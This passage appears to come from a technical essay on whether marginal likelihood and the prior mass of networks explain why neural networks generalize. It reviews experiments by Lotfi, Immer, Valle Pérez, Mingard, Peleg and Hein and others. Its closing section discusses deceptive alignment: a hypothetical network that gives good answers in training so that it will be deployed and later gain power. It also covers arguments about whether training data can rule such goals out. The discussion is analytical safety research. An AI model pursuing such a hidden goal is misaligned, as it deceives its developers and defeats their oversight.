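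Lotfi and colleagues repeated the architecture comparison without tuning the priors. They trained 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes. The plain convolutional networks had up to five blocks, with between 2 and 32 channels in the first layer. The residual networks had between 8 and 32 layers for CIFAR-10, and between 20 and 101 for CIFAR-100. They trained all networks for 250 passes through the data with the same optimizer settings.

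For each network they computed the Laplace estimate of the LML, using the same layer-by-layer approximation as Immer's group. They also estimated the accuracy of the Bayesian model average by drawing 20 settings of the weights from the Laplace Gaussian and averaging the predictions. They then ranked the networks by each estimate and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

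On CIFAR-100, the correlation between LML and accuracy was positive when the prior precision was 100, a standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight. It was negative at a precision of 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 3) and more negative at 0.001 (about 32). Changing the prior had little effect on the networks' accuracy but changed their ranking by LML. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

The Laplace formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a small network has 20,000 weights and a training loss of 0.3 nats per image, and a large one has 100,000 weights and a loss of 0.05. The large network then fits 50,000 images better by 12,500 nats. Suppose also that every direction has a curvature of 1, that changing the prior does not change the fit, and that the term for the size of the weights is negligible.

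| Prior precision | Penalty, small network (nats) | Penalty, large network (nats) | Network with the higher LML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 500 | large, by 12,100 |
| 0.1 | 24,000 | 119,900 | small, by 83,400 |
| 0.001 | 69,100 | 345,400 | small, by 263,900 |

When the prior is precise, the ranking depends on how well each network fits the data. With a vague prior, the ranking runs roughly from the smallest network to the largest. Larger networks were usually more accurate on these images, so the correlation between marginal likelihood and accuracy becomes negative.

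The LML ranked networks less well by test log-likelihood, which also reflects how well a network's predicted probabilities match its errors. On CIFAR-10, the LML was almost uncorrelated with test log-likelihood even at high precision, and the correlation was negative at low precision. On CIFAR-100 with a precision of 0.1, the correlation was positive among the ResNets but negative among the plain convolutional networks, so a correlation pooled over both families can hide a failure in one of them.

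In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Lotfi and colleagues trained six well-known architectures, with between 62,000 and 20 million weights, on subsets of CIFAR-10 containing between 250 and 45,000 images. The correlation between the LML and the test log-likelihood was positive for small subsets and negative for large ones, which matches the Fourier example. But the LML estimate also fell steadily as the number of weights grew, so a bias against large networks would produce the same pattern. If small networks do better on 250 images and large ones on 45,000, a criterion that always ranks small networks higher will agree with test performance on the small subsets and disagree with it on the large ones.

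### Tuning the prior

The fixed priors in these tests differ from what Immer's group recommended, so a defender of the method could fairly object to them. Lotfi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with priors tuned by Immer's procedure. When they tuned a separate precision for each layer, the LML correlated positively with accuracy. When they tuned a single precision for the whole network, the correlation was positive over all 25 networks but negative among the plain convolutional networks alone. MacKay saw the same difference between one prior scale and several.

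They explain that tuning removes most of the vague priors, which also removes the part of the log marginal likelihood that is unrelated to accuracy.

The two groups therefore agree about the case that Immer's group tested but disagree about what follows from it. Lotfi and colleagues stress that nothing in the theory picks out one scale per layer as the right amount of tuning. One scale for the whole network was too little, and a separate mean and variance for every weight would be too much, because the prior could then memorize the data. Someone who has a new kind of network and doesn't already know which networks generalize can't tell whether the amount of tuning is right.

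Tuning can also exclude good solutions. Suppose the weights that generalize best are large, while some smaller weights fit moderately well. A prior wide enough to make the large weights probable would also cover many settings that fit badly. With limited data, the LML can be higher for a narrower prior that covers only the moderately good solutions. With more data, the better fit of the large weights eventually gives the wider prior the higher LML.

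These results support a weaker form of the ranking claim, namely that among image classifiers of familiar types, with one tuned prior scale per layer, a higher estimated LML tends to go with higher accuracy. This correlation is useful to an engineer without validation data. But it is weak evidence that the marginal likelihood explains generalization, because it depends on a choice that people made after seeing which choices work.

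### The CLML and ordinary validation

Lotfi and colleagues also ranked the 25 networks by the CLML, which leaves out the early terms of the LML. They trained each network on 80% of the training images and fitted a Laplace Gaussian to the trained network. They used 5% of the images to rescale the Gaussian and computed the CLML on the remaining 15%, again with 20 draws. The CLML correlated positively with accuracy on both data sets, for both high and low prior precisions.

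The largest plain convolutional networks did not fit the trend. They were accurate, but their CLML was low because they were overconfident, and a few confident mistakes can make the likelihood very low. Lotfi and colleagues reduced this overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides a network's outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This improved the correlation between CLML and accuracy, especially for the large networks. They also replaced the Laplace Gaussian with posterior samples drawn by adding noise to gradient descent. The results were similar, and the largest networks were again the exceptions.

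Andreas Kirsch disputed how much these results show. In a post for ICLR, he describes an error he found in the code for the first version of the paper. The code computed the ordinary validation loss of the averaged predictions, in which each held-out image counts separately, instead of the CLML. In their published reply, Lotfi and her coauthors thanked him and said that the error affected one panel of one figure, and that rerunning the experiment with the correct quantity gave qualitatively the same result.

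They also said that the CLML tracked accuracy better than the validation loss, but this depends on which validation loss is used. The loss of the single trained network correlated negatively with accuracy among the ResNets and over all the networks at a prior precision of 0.1 on CIFAR-100. The loss of the averaged predictions, which the faulty code had computed, tracked accuracy well. Kirsch concluded that this loss tracked it better than the CLML, while the current version of the paper calls the two similar.

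Kirsch then overlaid the plots and found that, for the plain convolutional networks, the CLML values almost coincided with the validation losses of the single trained networks. Raising the number of draws from 20 to 100 made almost no difference. Lotfi's group took this as a sign that 20 draws were enough. Kirsch suspected that even 100 were too few, or that the Laplace Gaussian matched the posterior too poorly.

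Arithmetic supports Kirsch. The held-out set is 15% of 50,000 images, or 7,500. The estimate is the average, over 20 sampled networks, of the joint probability that each gives to all 7,500 labels. This average is at most the largest of the 20 probabilities and at least a twentieth of it, so their logarithms differ by at most ln 20, or about 3 nats, which is 0.0004 nats per image. The estimated CLML is therefore almost exactly the ordinary validation loss of whichever sampled network did best on those images. An exact calculation would keep updating the posterior as it scored the held-out images, but 20 fixed networks cannot represent those updates.

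The CLML's good performance on these networks therefore shows mainly that performance on held-out images predicts test accuracy, which was already clear. It also can't show that the early terms of the LML caused the bad rankings. As Kirsch points out, the paper estimated the LML with the Laplace formula and the CLML by sampling, so the two criteria differ in more than the terms they include.

### Is the estimate at fault?

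Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses of the Laplace estimate and illustrate one with a model that has a single weight w. Each measurement is sin(w) plus noise with variance 1, and the prior on w is uniform between −α and α. Because the sine repeats, the posterior has multiple equally high peaks. If sin(w) is about 0.5 and there is plenty of data, there are 4 peaks when α = 2π and 40 when α = 20π. The wider prior is a tenth as dense but covers ten times as many peaks, so the true marginal likelihood is the same. The Laplace approximation covers only one peak, so its estimate is ten times lower for the wider prior.

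Neural networks also have many peaks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 100 neurons gives at least 100! (about e³⁶⁴) copies of each solution. Counting only one copy lowers the estimate by about 364 nats, which is only 0.007 nats per image over 50,000 images. To lower it by 0.1 nats per image, the approximation would have to miss about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ equally good peaks. Deep networks may have that many, but the sine example alone doesn't show that missed peaks explain the bad rankings.

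Errors in the width of a single peak could matter more, because they add up over all the weights. The CLML procedure gives a hint of their size. Before drawing networks from the Laplace Gaussian, Lotfi and colleagues multiplied its covariance by a factor chosen to keep the averaged predictions accurate. The best factor was generally between 0.1 and 0.001, so the Gaussian was generally 3 to 30 times too wide for its samples to predict well. If the true posterior were ten times narrower than the Gaussian in every direction that the data determine, the Laplace LML would be too high by 2.3 nats for each of those directions. This error has the opposite sign to the error from missing peaks, so we can't tell whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

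The layer-by-layer approximation adds an error of its own. With 50,000 images and 10 classes, the matrix it approximates can have at most 500,000 directions with any curvature. In a network with ten million weights, at least 9.5 million directions should then have no curvature and add no penalty. The product of small matrices can exceed this limit and assign a little curvature to all ten million. These false curvatures have little effect when the prior is precise, because they are far below λ, but even a tiny curvature can exceed a vague prior's λ of 0.001. An estimate with this flaw would therefore penalize large networks when the prior is vague, even if the exact LML did not.

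Lotfi's group answers that the approximate results look like their exact ones and that theory predicts them. This argument is reasonable, because the penalty for vague priors is real and the exact LML would also include it, but it concerns only the direction of the effect. Without an exact LML for any of the 25 networks, we can't say at which prior precision the exact ranking would turn negative, or whether it would at all.

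One group of experiments in the paper combines a neural network with an exact LML. In deep kernel learning, a network turns each input into a few features, and a Gaussian process makes predictions from them. Training treats the network's weights as hyperparameters and adjusts them to maximize the LML or the CLML. The tests in which the CLML's advantage shrank as the data grew were small regression problems of this kind, with 100 to 700 training points. Lotfi and colleagues also tested transfer, where a model trains on one task and is then applied to a related one. In one test, the model learned from handwritten characters in the Omniglot collection and classified those in another, EMNIST. In the other, it estimated head angles in photographs of people it had not seen.

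| Task and measure | Type of kernel | Trained with the LML | Trained with the CLML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, accuracy (%) | cosine | 73.06 ± 2.36 | 75.34 ± 0.35 |
| Characters, accuracy (%) | cosine, normalized | 75.06 ± 1.10 | 76.03 ± 0.57 |
| Characters, accuracy (%) | linear | 75.97 ± 0.70 | 75.64 ± 0.38 |
| Head angle, squared error | radial basis function | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.066 ± 0.08 |
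| Head angle, squared error | spectral | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.076 ± 0.05 |

The paper calls these clear improvements. The CLML did better in four of the five comparisons, but the ranges are standard errors over ten runs, and no difference exceeds its combined standard error. The transfer results are therefore weak evidence. The regression results are better evidence that the exact LML can mislead when a network is involved, but they concern tuning a single model rather than ranking different ones.

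### Variational estimates

The other common way to estimate the LML of a network is variational Bayes, which puts a simpler distribution q, usually a Gaussian, in place of the posterior and maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = average of ln p(D | w, M) under q − KL(q ‖ prior)

The ELBO equals the LML minus the divergence of q from the true posterior. It is therefore never higher than the LML, and equals it only if q is the posterior. People want to use the ELBO to choose models, so it matters whether the gap changes which model they choose.

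In *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026) proved that it can, and that the direction depends on the shape of q. They studied linear regression with Gaussian noise, where the exact answer is available for comparison. The fitting procedure alternates between improving q and improving two hyperparameters, which set the signal strength and the noise variance. The model underfits if the estimated signal-to-noise ratio is too low, because it treats real structure in the data as noise, and it fits the noise if the ratio is too high.

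A small example of the mechanism uses two weights with standard normal priors and 20 measurements of their sum, each with a noise variance of 1. The data constrain the sum but not the difference, so the weights are strongly negatively correlated in the exact posterior, and the variance of their sum is 0.049. A q with a diagonal covariance treats the weights as independent, so their errors don't cancel, and the variance of the sum under the best such q is 0.095. A q with a covariance of rank one lets the weights vary only along a single line. The best q of this form has almost all its variation in the difference, and the variance of the sum drops to 0.001.

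These variances affect the noise estimate, which is the average squared error of the fit plus the variance of the predictions at the training points. With a diagonal covariance, the noise estimate is too high and the signal estimate too low, so the model underfits. Harvey and colleagues proved that the same happens with a common compromise, a low-rank matrix plus a diagonal one. With a low-rank covariance alone, the noise estimate is too low and the signal estimate too high, so the model overfits. They know of nobody who uses a low-rank covariance alone in practice, but they suspect that a popular approximation for Gaussian processes overfits for the same reason.

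The theorems were checked on many data sets of 20 points, with a model that had 1,024 features. The diagonal and mixed forms underestimated the signal-to-noise ratio, and the low-rank form overestimated it. All the errors shrank with more data and as the rank approached 1,024, where q can match the posterior exactly.

Tuning the width of the prior, the usual remedy, prevented overfitting with the low-rank form. With the diagonal form, it made the underestimate worse, because the diagonal q also has too little total variance, which pulls the estimated prior width down.

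The proofs cover only linear regression, and Harvey and colleagues leave more complex models to future work. The result is still relevant to networks, where diagonal covariances are popular because they take little compute. In the linear model, with the same data and prior, the exact LML would have led to a good choice, but the ELBO led to a bad one. So if an ELBO ranks networks badly, that is weak evidence about the LML.

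### Work on better estimates

Since 2021, most work on these problems has focused on the estimates rather than the ranking claim. Lotfi's group mentions 2022 work by Antorán and others on making the Laplace estimate less sensitive to how a network's weights are parametrized. *Stochastic Marginal Likelihood Gradients using Neural Tangent Kernels* (2023), by Immer, Van Der Ouderaa and colleagues, introduced lower bounds that remove the need to pass through the whole data set for each hyperparameter update.

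The estimate can also be used for a less demanding task than ranking, which is checking whether a symmetry built into a network suits the data. For example, a network may be built to give the same answer for an image and its rotated copy. Training loss is no help here, since a network without the symmetry can fit at least as well. The marginal likelihood can help because a model with a true symmetry built in assigns no probability to data sets that violate it, which leaves more for those that don't. Lotfi and colleagues reject the general rule of picking the model with the higher LML, but they count this use among the clear successes of the marginal likelihood.

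For variational estimates, Harvey and colleagues suggest changing the objective to suit the assumed shape of q, or using tighter bounds. They also found that giving the likelihood more weight can correct the underestimated signal. The right weight depends on how closely q can match the posterior, so it has to be tuned. The tuned objective is no longer a bound on the original model's LML.

Tighter bounds would help with ranking only if they were about equally tight for every network. Suppose the true LMLs of two networks are −20,000 and −25,000 nats, and their bounds fall short by 12,000 and 2,000. The bounds are then −32,000 and −27,000, which reverses the ranking. If the first network has a million weights, a shortfall of 12,000 nats is an error of only 0.012 nats per weight.

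## Experiments on the prior mass of networks that fit the data

The prior-mass claim concerns a single architecture, so researchers can test it without ranking networks and, in small cases, without estimating a marginal likelihood. They repeatedly draw a network's weights at random from the prior and record which function the network computes. The share of draws that produce a given function estimates its prior probability. To study learning, they keep only the draws that label every training example correctly and test those networks on new inputs. The claim holds if most of them do well.

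The method needs many draws because few of them fit the data. A network that labelled two classes by coin flips would fit 16 examples about once in 65,000 draws and 50 examples about once in 10¹⁵. Real networks fit real images more often than that, but still too rarely for sampling to work on large training sets. For the convolutional network that Valle Pérez and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST images, the error bound of 13.4% corresponds to a prior mass of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, so they had to estimate it with a Gaussian process.

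### A linear model that memorizes

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that the random-labels puzzle arises even without a deep network. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the pixels into a probability, with 784 weights and a bias. They trained it on 800 MNIST images, half zeros and half ones. With weak regularization, the model fitted the true labels and did well on 10,000 other images. It also fitted random labels perfectly, but then did no better than chance on new images.

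They computed the Laplace estimate of the linear model's marginal likelihood and compared it with that of a null model, which gives every label a probability of ½ and so has a log marginal likelihood of −800 ln 2, or about −555 nats. The strength of the regularization sets the width of the prior. With random labels, the null model had the higher marginal likelihood at every strength. With true labels, the linear model had the higher marginal likelihood over a range of strengths, and its test loss was lowest at the strength where its marginal likelihood was highest.

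The account explains accuracy less well. At the weakest regularization, the null model had the higher marginal likelihood even with the true labels, although the linear model still classified new images correctly. The linear model's predictions were overconfident, and the vague prior lowered its marginal likelihood further. The experiment also doesn't measure how much of the prior mass belongs to functions that generalize. It shows that true labels are more probable than random ones under a suitable prior. The prior-mass claim requires this, but it isn't enough to establish the claim.

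Smith and Le also trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate, which sets the step size. They proposed that the noise from small batches drives the weights out of narrow minima and towards broad ones, where the marginal likelihood is larger. If they are right, the optimizer's settings help determine whether training reaches the regions with the most prior mass.

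### The functions that random networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues counted functions directly, using a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. If all were equally probable, even ten billion random draws of the weights would almost certainly not produce any function twice.

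Some functions came up repeatedly. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the r-th most common had a probability close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. This is a form of Zipf's law, and it gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. If the law also holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the billion most common functions hold about a quarter of the prior mass, although they make up fewer than one in 10²⁹ of all functions.

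All the high-probability functions were also simple. The researchers measured a Boolean function's complexity by how well a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, the kind that file-compression programs use, could compress the string of 128 zeros and ones that represents the function. Probability also correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

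For a larger network, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 250 random settings of a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how each labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They estimated the probability of each labelling with a Gaussian process. The more probable labellings were again simpler, by a measure that counts how many images lie close to a boundary between classes. To check the Gaussian process, the researchers compared it with ten million draws from a real network on ten images, and the probabilities agreed closely. This is a weak check, because ten images have only 1,024 possible labellings and the researchers then applied the approximation to 10,000 images.

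The Boolean network's test error rose with the complexity of the function it was trained to learn, and it did not generalize on random functions. A prior that favours simple functions helps only if the true function is simple.

### Weakening the preference for simple functions

A correlation between simplicity and generalization could arise from some other property of networks. Testing this requires changing the prior and seeing whether generalization changes with it. Widening the weight distribution of a ReLU network barely alters its prior over functions, so *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* uses tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. When the weights of a deep tanh network are large, the network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and its preference for simple functions weakens.

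They built networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units for the same seven-input problem and drew the weights with standard deviations from 1 to 8. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64, with 1,000 random starting points. On simple target functions, networks whose weights had a standard deviation of 8 made far more errors than those with a standard deviation of 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing.

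Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the networks with large weights, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Most of the mass still lies on complex functions, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, while the probability of each function falls by less than half. In the networks with small weights, the probability halves with each extra bit, so every level of complexity receives about the same total mass.

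A rough calculation shows how much it matters how quickly prior probability falls with complexity. Suppose there are 2ᴷ functions at each level of complexity K from 1 to 128, and the target function has K = 40. If each function's probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, each level holds 1/128 of the mass and the target has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁷. Functions unrelated to the target fit 64 examples only by luck, so those that fit hold at most 2⁻⁶⁴ of the prior mass. The target outweighs them by a factor of about 130,000. If each function's probability is instead proportional to 2⁻ᴷᐟ², the target's probability is about 2⁻⁸⁶, and the unrelated functions that fit outweigh it by a factor of several million.

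Another experiment trained networks on 100 of the inputs and discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. Raising the limit beyond the complexity of the target made little difference to the networks with small weights, because they rarely produced complex functions. For a learner with no preference among functions, the error grew steadily as the limit rose. Extra capacity therefore did harm mainly when the prior gave weight to the added functions.

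The size of the initial weights affects training as well as the prior, so the comparison could still mislead. To address this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome without training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its prior mass by (1 − ε)ᵐ, the chance that a function with error ε fits m random examples, using the errors of the five best functions at that level. The predicted distribution of complexities closely matched that of the functions a variant of SGD found, for both weight sizes, several targets and several training set sizes. This is the best experimental support for the prior-mass claim, because they changed the prior on purpose and the Bayesian calculation predicted the result.

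Larger weights and more layers also raised the test error of tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Random networks with larger weights produced more complex labellings of the MNIST images. But nobody can calculate the likelihoods for networks of this size, so the larger weights might have raised the error through their effect on training. Mingard and colleagues claim to explain only why flexible networks generalize at all, and they treat differences between networks that already generalize as a separate question.

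### Guess and check

Chiang and colleagues (2023) applied random sampling to real images in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. Their procedure, Guess and Check, draws weights at random until a network classifies a small training set perfectly. According to *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024), they found that these networks generalize about as well as networks trained by SGD with a similar loss. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalization comes mainly from the architecture and only secondarily from the optimizer.

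Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. They used 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 networks trained by SGD and 2,000 found by random sampling. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and random sampling 82.8%. With a standard initialization, which scales each layer's weights according to the layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of random sampling stayed about the same.

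The large starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies the outputs by the same constant and leaves the predicted classes unchanged. With large weights, the outputs are so big that the loss is nearly zero as soon as the network classifies the examples correctly. The gradients then become tiny and training practically stops, often with a boundary that passes close to some of the examples. The scale of the weights doesn't affect random sampling, which depends only on the predicted classes.

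Chance accuracy on this task is about 50%, so random networks that fit 16 images improved on chance by about 70% as much as well-trained ones did. Whether the prior-mass claim holds here depends on what counts as generalizing. Among the functions that fit, most of the prior mass seems to lie on ones that do much better than guessing, but functions as good as those found by SGD must be rare, as Peleg and Hein point out. When they started SGD from randomly sampled networks that already made no training errors, test accuracy improved in almost every case.

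They then varied the size of the network, using two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three architectures.

| Change to the network | Accuracy of random networks that fit | Accuracy of trained networks | Share of random networks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More units per layer | about the same | rises | about the same |
| More layers | falls | falls or stays the same | falls |

Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which finds boundaries farther from the training examples as the network gets wider. They attribute the harm from extra depth to the architecture, and add that deeper networks can do better with more data. The width result is a problem for Wilson's argument that good solutions take up an ever larger share of weight space as networks grow. But it agrees with a prediction by Valle Pérez and colleagues that a function's prior probability should hardly change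 with the number of weights once the network is flexible enough.

Chiang and colleagues reported that wider random networks do better, but this result depended on how they rescaled the loss. They divided each network's output by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices and compared networks with similar rescaled losses. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output changes with the input, wider random networks did worse at a given loss. The table avoids this problem because it uses average accuracy, which does not depend on either rescaling.

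Sixteen images may be too few to tell how well random networks generalize. A function with a 17% error rate fits 16 independent examples about one time in twenty, so a training set that small does little to rule it out. The probability that it fits 1,000 examples is about e⁻¹⁸⁶. Random networks that fit thousands of images might therefore generalize much better than the ones Peleg and Hein found, but nobody can find such networks by sampling. The largest training sets Peleg and Hein used for random sampling had 32 images.

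### Small networks inside large ones

Theory can cover networks too large to sample. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024), by Buzaglo and colleagues, considers networks whose weights can take only a fixed set of values and whose training labels come from a smaller teacher network. It shows that a large network drawn at random from those that fit the data probably generalizes, because many settings of the large network's weights compute the teacher's function.

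Suppose the teacher has 10 hidden units, and the large network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and one output, with 256 possible values for each weight. The large network copies the teacher if 10 of its units have the right values for their 7,850 weights and the other 990 units have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those 990 units can then take any values. So only 8,840 of the 785,000 weights have to be right, and the prior mass of the teacher's function is at least 256⁻⁸⁸⁴⁰, or about e⁻⁴⁹⁰²⁰. With a million examples, the prior-mass bound then limits the error to about 5%, whereas a bound that counted all the weights would be useless.

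The proof breaks down when weights can take any real value, because a random weight then has zero probability of being exactly zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the proof to continuous weights by showing that all networks in a region around each copy of the teacher compute nearly the same function. If the teacher has width w and depth d and the large network has width W and depth D, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most of the order of wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of inputs and outputs. The teacher can be the smallest network that approximates the true function closely enough, and nobody needs to know its size in advance.

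These bounds are still loose. For a network with ten layers of 1,000 units and a teacher with two layers of 10, wdWD is 200,000, so the bound is informative only with more than 200,000 examples. That is far fewer than the network's roughly ten million weights, but more than the 50,000 images in Zhang's experiments. The bound also gets worse as the network gets wider, whereas Peleg and Hein found that width made no difference to random networks.

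Madhow and Wang also allow a fraction ε of the training labels to be wrong. Their bound on the error is then on the order of Wε, where W is the network's width, in the limit of plentiful data and suitably growing depth. For a network of width 1,000, the bound is useful only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. So the theorem shows that random networks can generalize despite memorizing a few wrong labels, but it doesn't yet explain benign interpolation at the noise levels of ordinary data sets.

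Both theorems assume that a small network can approximate the process that generates the labels, and they give no reason to think this is true of photographs or text.

### The prior mass around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the probability that random initial weights would land in the region around a trained network's weights where its predictions stay nearly the same. They move away from the trained weights in random directions and record how far they can go in each before the predictions change too much. With N weights, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of the Nth powers of these distances.

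Because N is so large, a few rare directions dominate this average, and a random sample almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose report that the simple estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improve it by sampling more often from directions in which the predictions change slowly. The corrected method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so they treat a larger estimate as more accurate.

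For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is nearly 12 factors of ten, or about 39 bits, for each of the 31 million weights, which computers usually store in 32 bits or fewer. Either the estimate is still far too low, or training has moved the weights to values that the initial distribution makes very improbable.

The comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute figure. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that overfit and generalize badly sit in smaller regions, as we would expect if the prior-mass claim is right. They also found that the region shrinks as a language model trains and its behaviour becomes more complex. But the claim is about total mass, which depends on the number of regions as well as their size. If each good region were 10¹⁰⁰ times as large as each bad one, but there were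 10²⁰⁰ times as many bad ones, the bad regions would hold almost all the mass.

### Does gradient descent follow the prior?

Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to their prior mass, but they had tested this only on a very small network. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by Mingard, Valle Pérez, Skalse and Louis, tested it on several standard networks and data sets by comparing how often SGD ended at each function with the function's posterior probability. The two correlated well, and the same tiny fraction of functions dominated both, so the paper concludes that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and is not the main source of the preference for simple functions. Peleg and Hein object that the posterior probabilities came from an approximation for infinitely wide networks. Scherlis and Belrose think exact proportionality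 probably fails for real networks, but they find it reasonable that the chance of ending in a particular low-loss region is proportional to the region's prior mass. If even this weaker form fails, the prior-mass claim can still be true of random weights, but it no longer explains why trained networks generalize, and the prior-mass bound no longer covers them. Departing from the prior helped in Peleg and Hein's experiment, where SGD found better functions than random sampling did, but the prior gives no assurance that departures will help elsewhere.

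### Small tasks and particular architectures

The experiments that count draws directly use 128 Boolean inputs or a few dozen images from two classes. The evidence for larger networks comes from Gaussian processes, or from changes in test error that the prior might explain. Mingard and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that SGD also helps networks learn useful features of the data, and that this probably accounts for much of deep networks' advantage on large data sets. They add that recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably owes much to biases from the optimizer, beyond the simplicity bias of random weights. The prior-mass claim is therefore best supported for small classification tasks, and it has hardly any direct evidence for large language models.

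Also, not all networks have a preference for simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (2024), by Teney and colleagues, repeated Chiang and colleagues' experiment with a different loss function and got the same result. But with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions, random networks that fitted the training data no longer generalized. The tanh networks with large weights lost much of their ability to generalize for a similar reason, although they could still represent the same functions.

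Researchers also have to choose how to measure simplicity. The Lempel–Ziv measure compresses a function's outputs in a particular order, so reordering the inputs can change which functions count as simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several measures give broadly similar results on the Boolean functions but detect different regularities, and they consider it an open question which one best captures the regularities of real data.

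## From the Bayesian account to a network's goals

The experiments on prior mass test networks on inputs like those in training, but a network's goal matters most in other situations, such as when it could do harm unnoticed. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, Bayes' rule leaves their prior odds unchanged, so much of the debate about schemers is about the prior.

### Two goals, one behaviour

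Consider two hypotheses about why a network gives good answers in training. Under G₁, it aims to help its users. Under G₂, it aims to gain power later and gives good answers so that its developers will deploy it. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the training data D:

p(G₁ | D) / p(G₂ | D) = [p(D | G₁) / p(D | G₂)] × [p(G₁) / p(G₂)]

The first ratio on the right is the Bayes factor and the second is the prior odds. If both networks would give the same answers with the same probabilities to every training question, D is equally probable under G₁ and G₂, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Odds that start at 100 to 1 in favour of G₁ are still 100 to 1 after a trillion examples.

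In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described image classifiers trained on two classes that differ in both shape and colour. A network that sorts by colour does as well on the training images as one that sorts by shape, and the two disagree only when someone swaps the colours. Hubinger said that trained networks always sort by colour. The labels fit both rules, so they can't be the reason.

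The marginal likelihood can't distinguish between the two goals either. It adds up the prior mass of every network that fits the training data, so the total could be e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ whether 1% or 99% of it belongs to networks with harmful goals. The PAC-Bayes bound and the CLML also don't depend on that share, as long as networks with and without harmful goals behave alike on inputs from the training distribution.

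The equality is exact for single functions, but regions of weight space need more care. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a region U around a simple but misaligned solution u with a region V around a complex but aligned solution v. An aligned system, in their usage, is one that tries to do what people want it to do. From Watanabe's formula for the marginal likelihood they obtain

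ln [p(U | D) / p(V | D)] ≈ n × [L(v) − L(u)] + [λ(v) − λ(u)] × ln n

where n is the number of examples, L is the average training loss and λ is the learning coefficient of each region taken by itself. If the losses are equal, the first term disappears but the second remains. Suppose λ is 100 for the simple solution and 110 for the complex one. Going from a million examples to a billion then multiplies the odds in favour of the simple solution by 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰. This happens because each region also contains weights that fit slightly less well than its best point. More data rule these out, and they rule out a larger share of the region around the complex solution. So the posterior odds equal the prior odds only if the prior odds count just the weights that match the training data as closely as the data demand.

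Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are mainly concerned with a case in which the aligned solution fits slightly better. They argue that human values involve many rules and exceptions, so a shortcut that satisfies most of them could be simpler and almost as accurate. The shortcut then has the higher posterior probability until n/ln n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. If the aligned solution has a loss lower by 0.0001 nats per example and a λ higher by 50, it becomes more probable only after about 7.9 million examples. If the two solutions had equal loss, no amount of data would make the aligned one more probable than the simpler shortcut, because the first term would be zero at every n.

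These results concern Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD need not find the most probable weights. As evidence that SGD behaves similarly, they cite Carroll and others (2025), who studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, that learned linear regression from examples in their input. SGD first approached a simple solution and later settled on a more complex one, as the formula would predict. The experiment supports the predicted order, but it doesn't show that simplicity favours harm, because the simple solution generalized while the complex one memorized.

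### Carlsmith's counting argument

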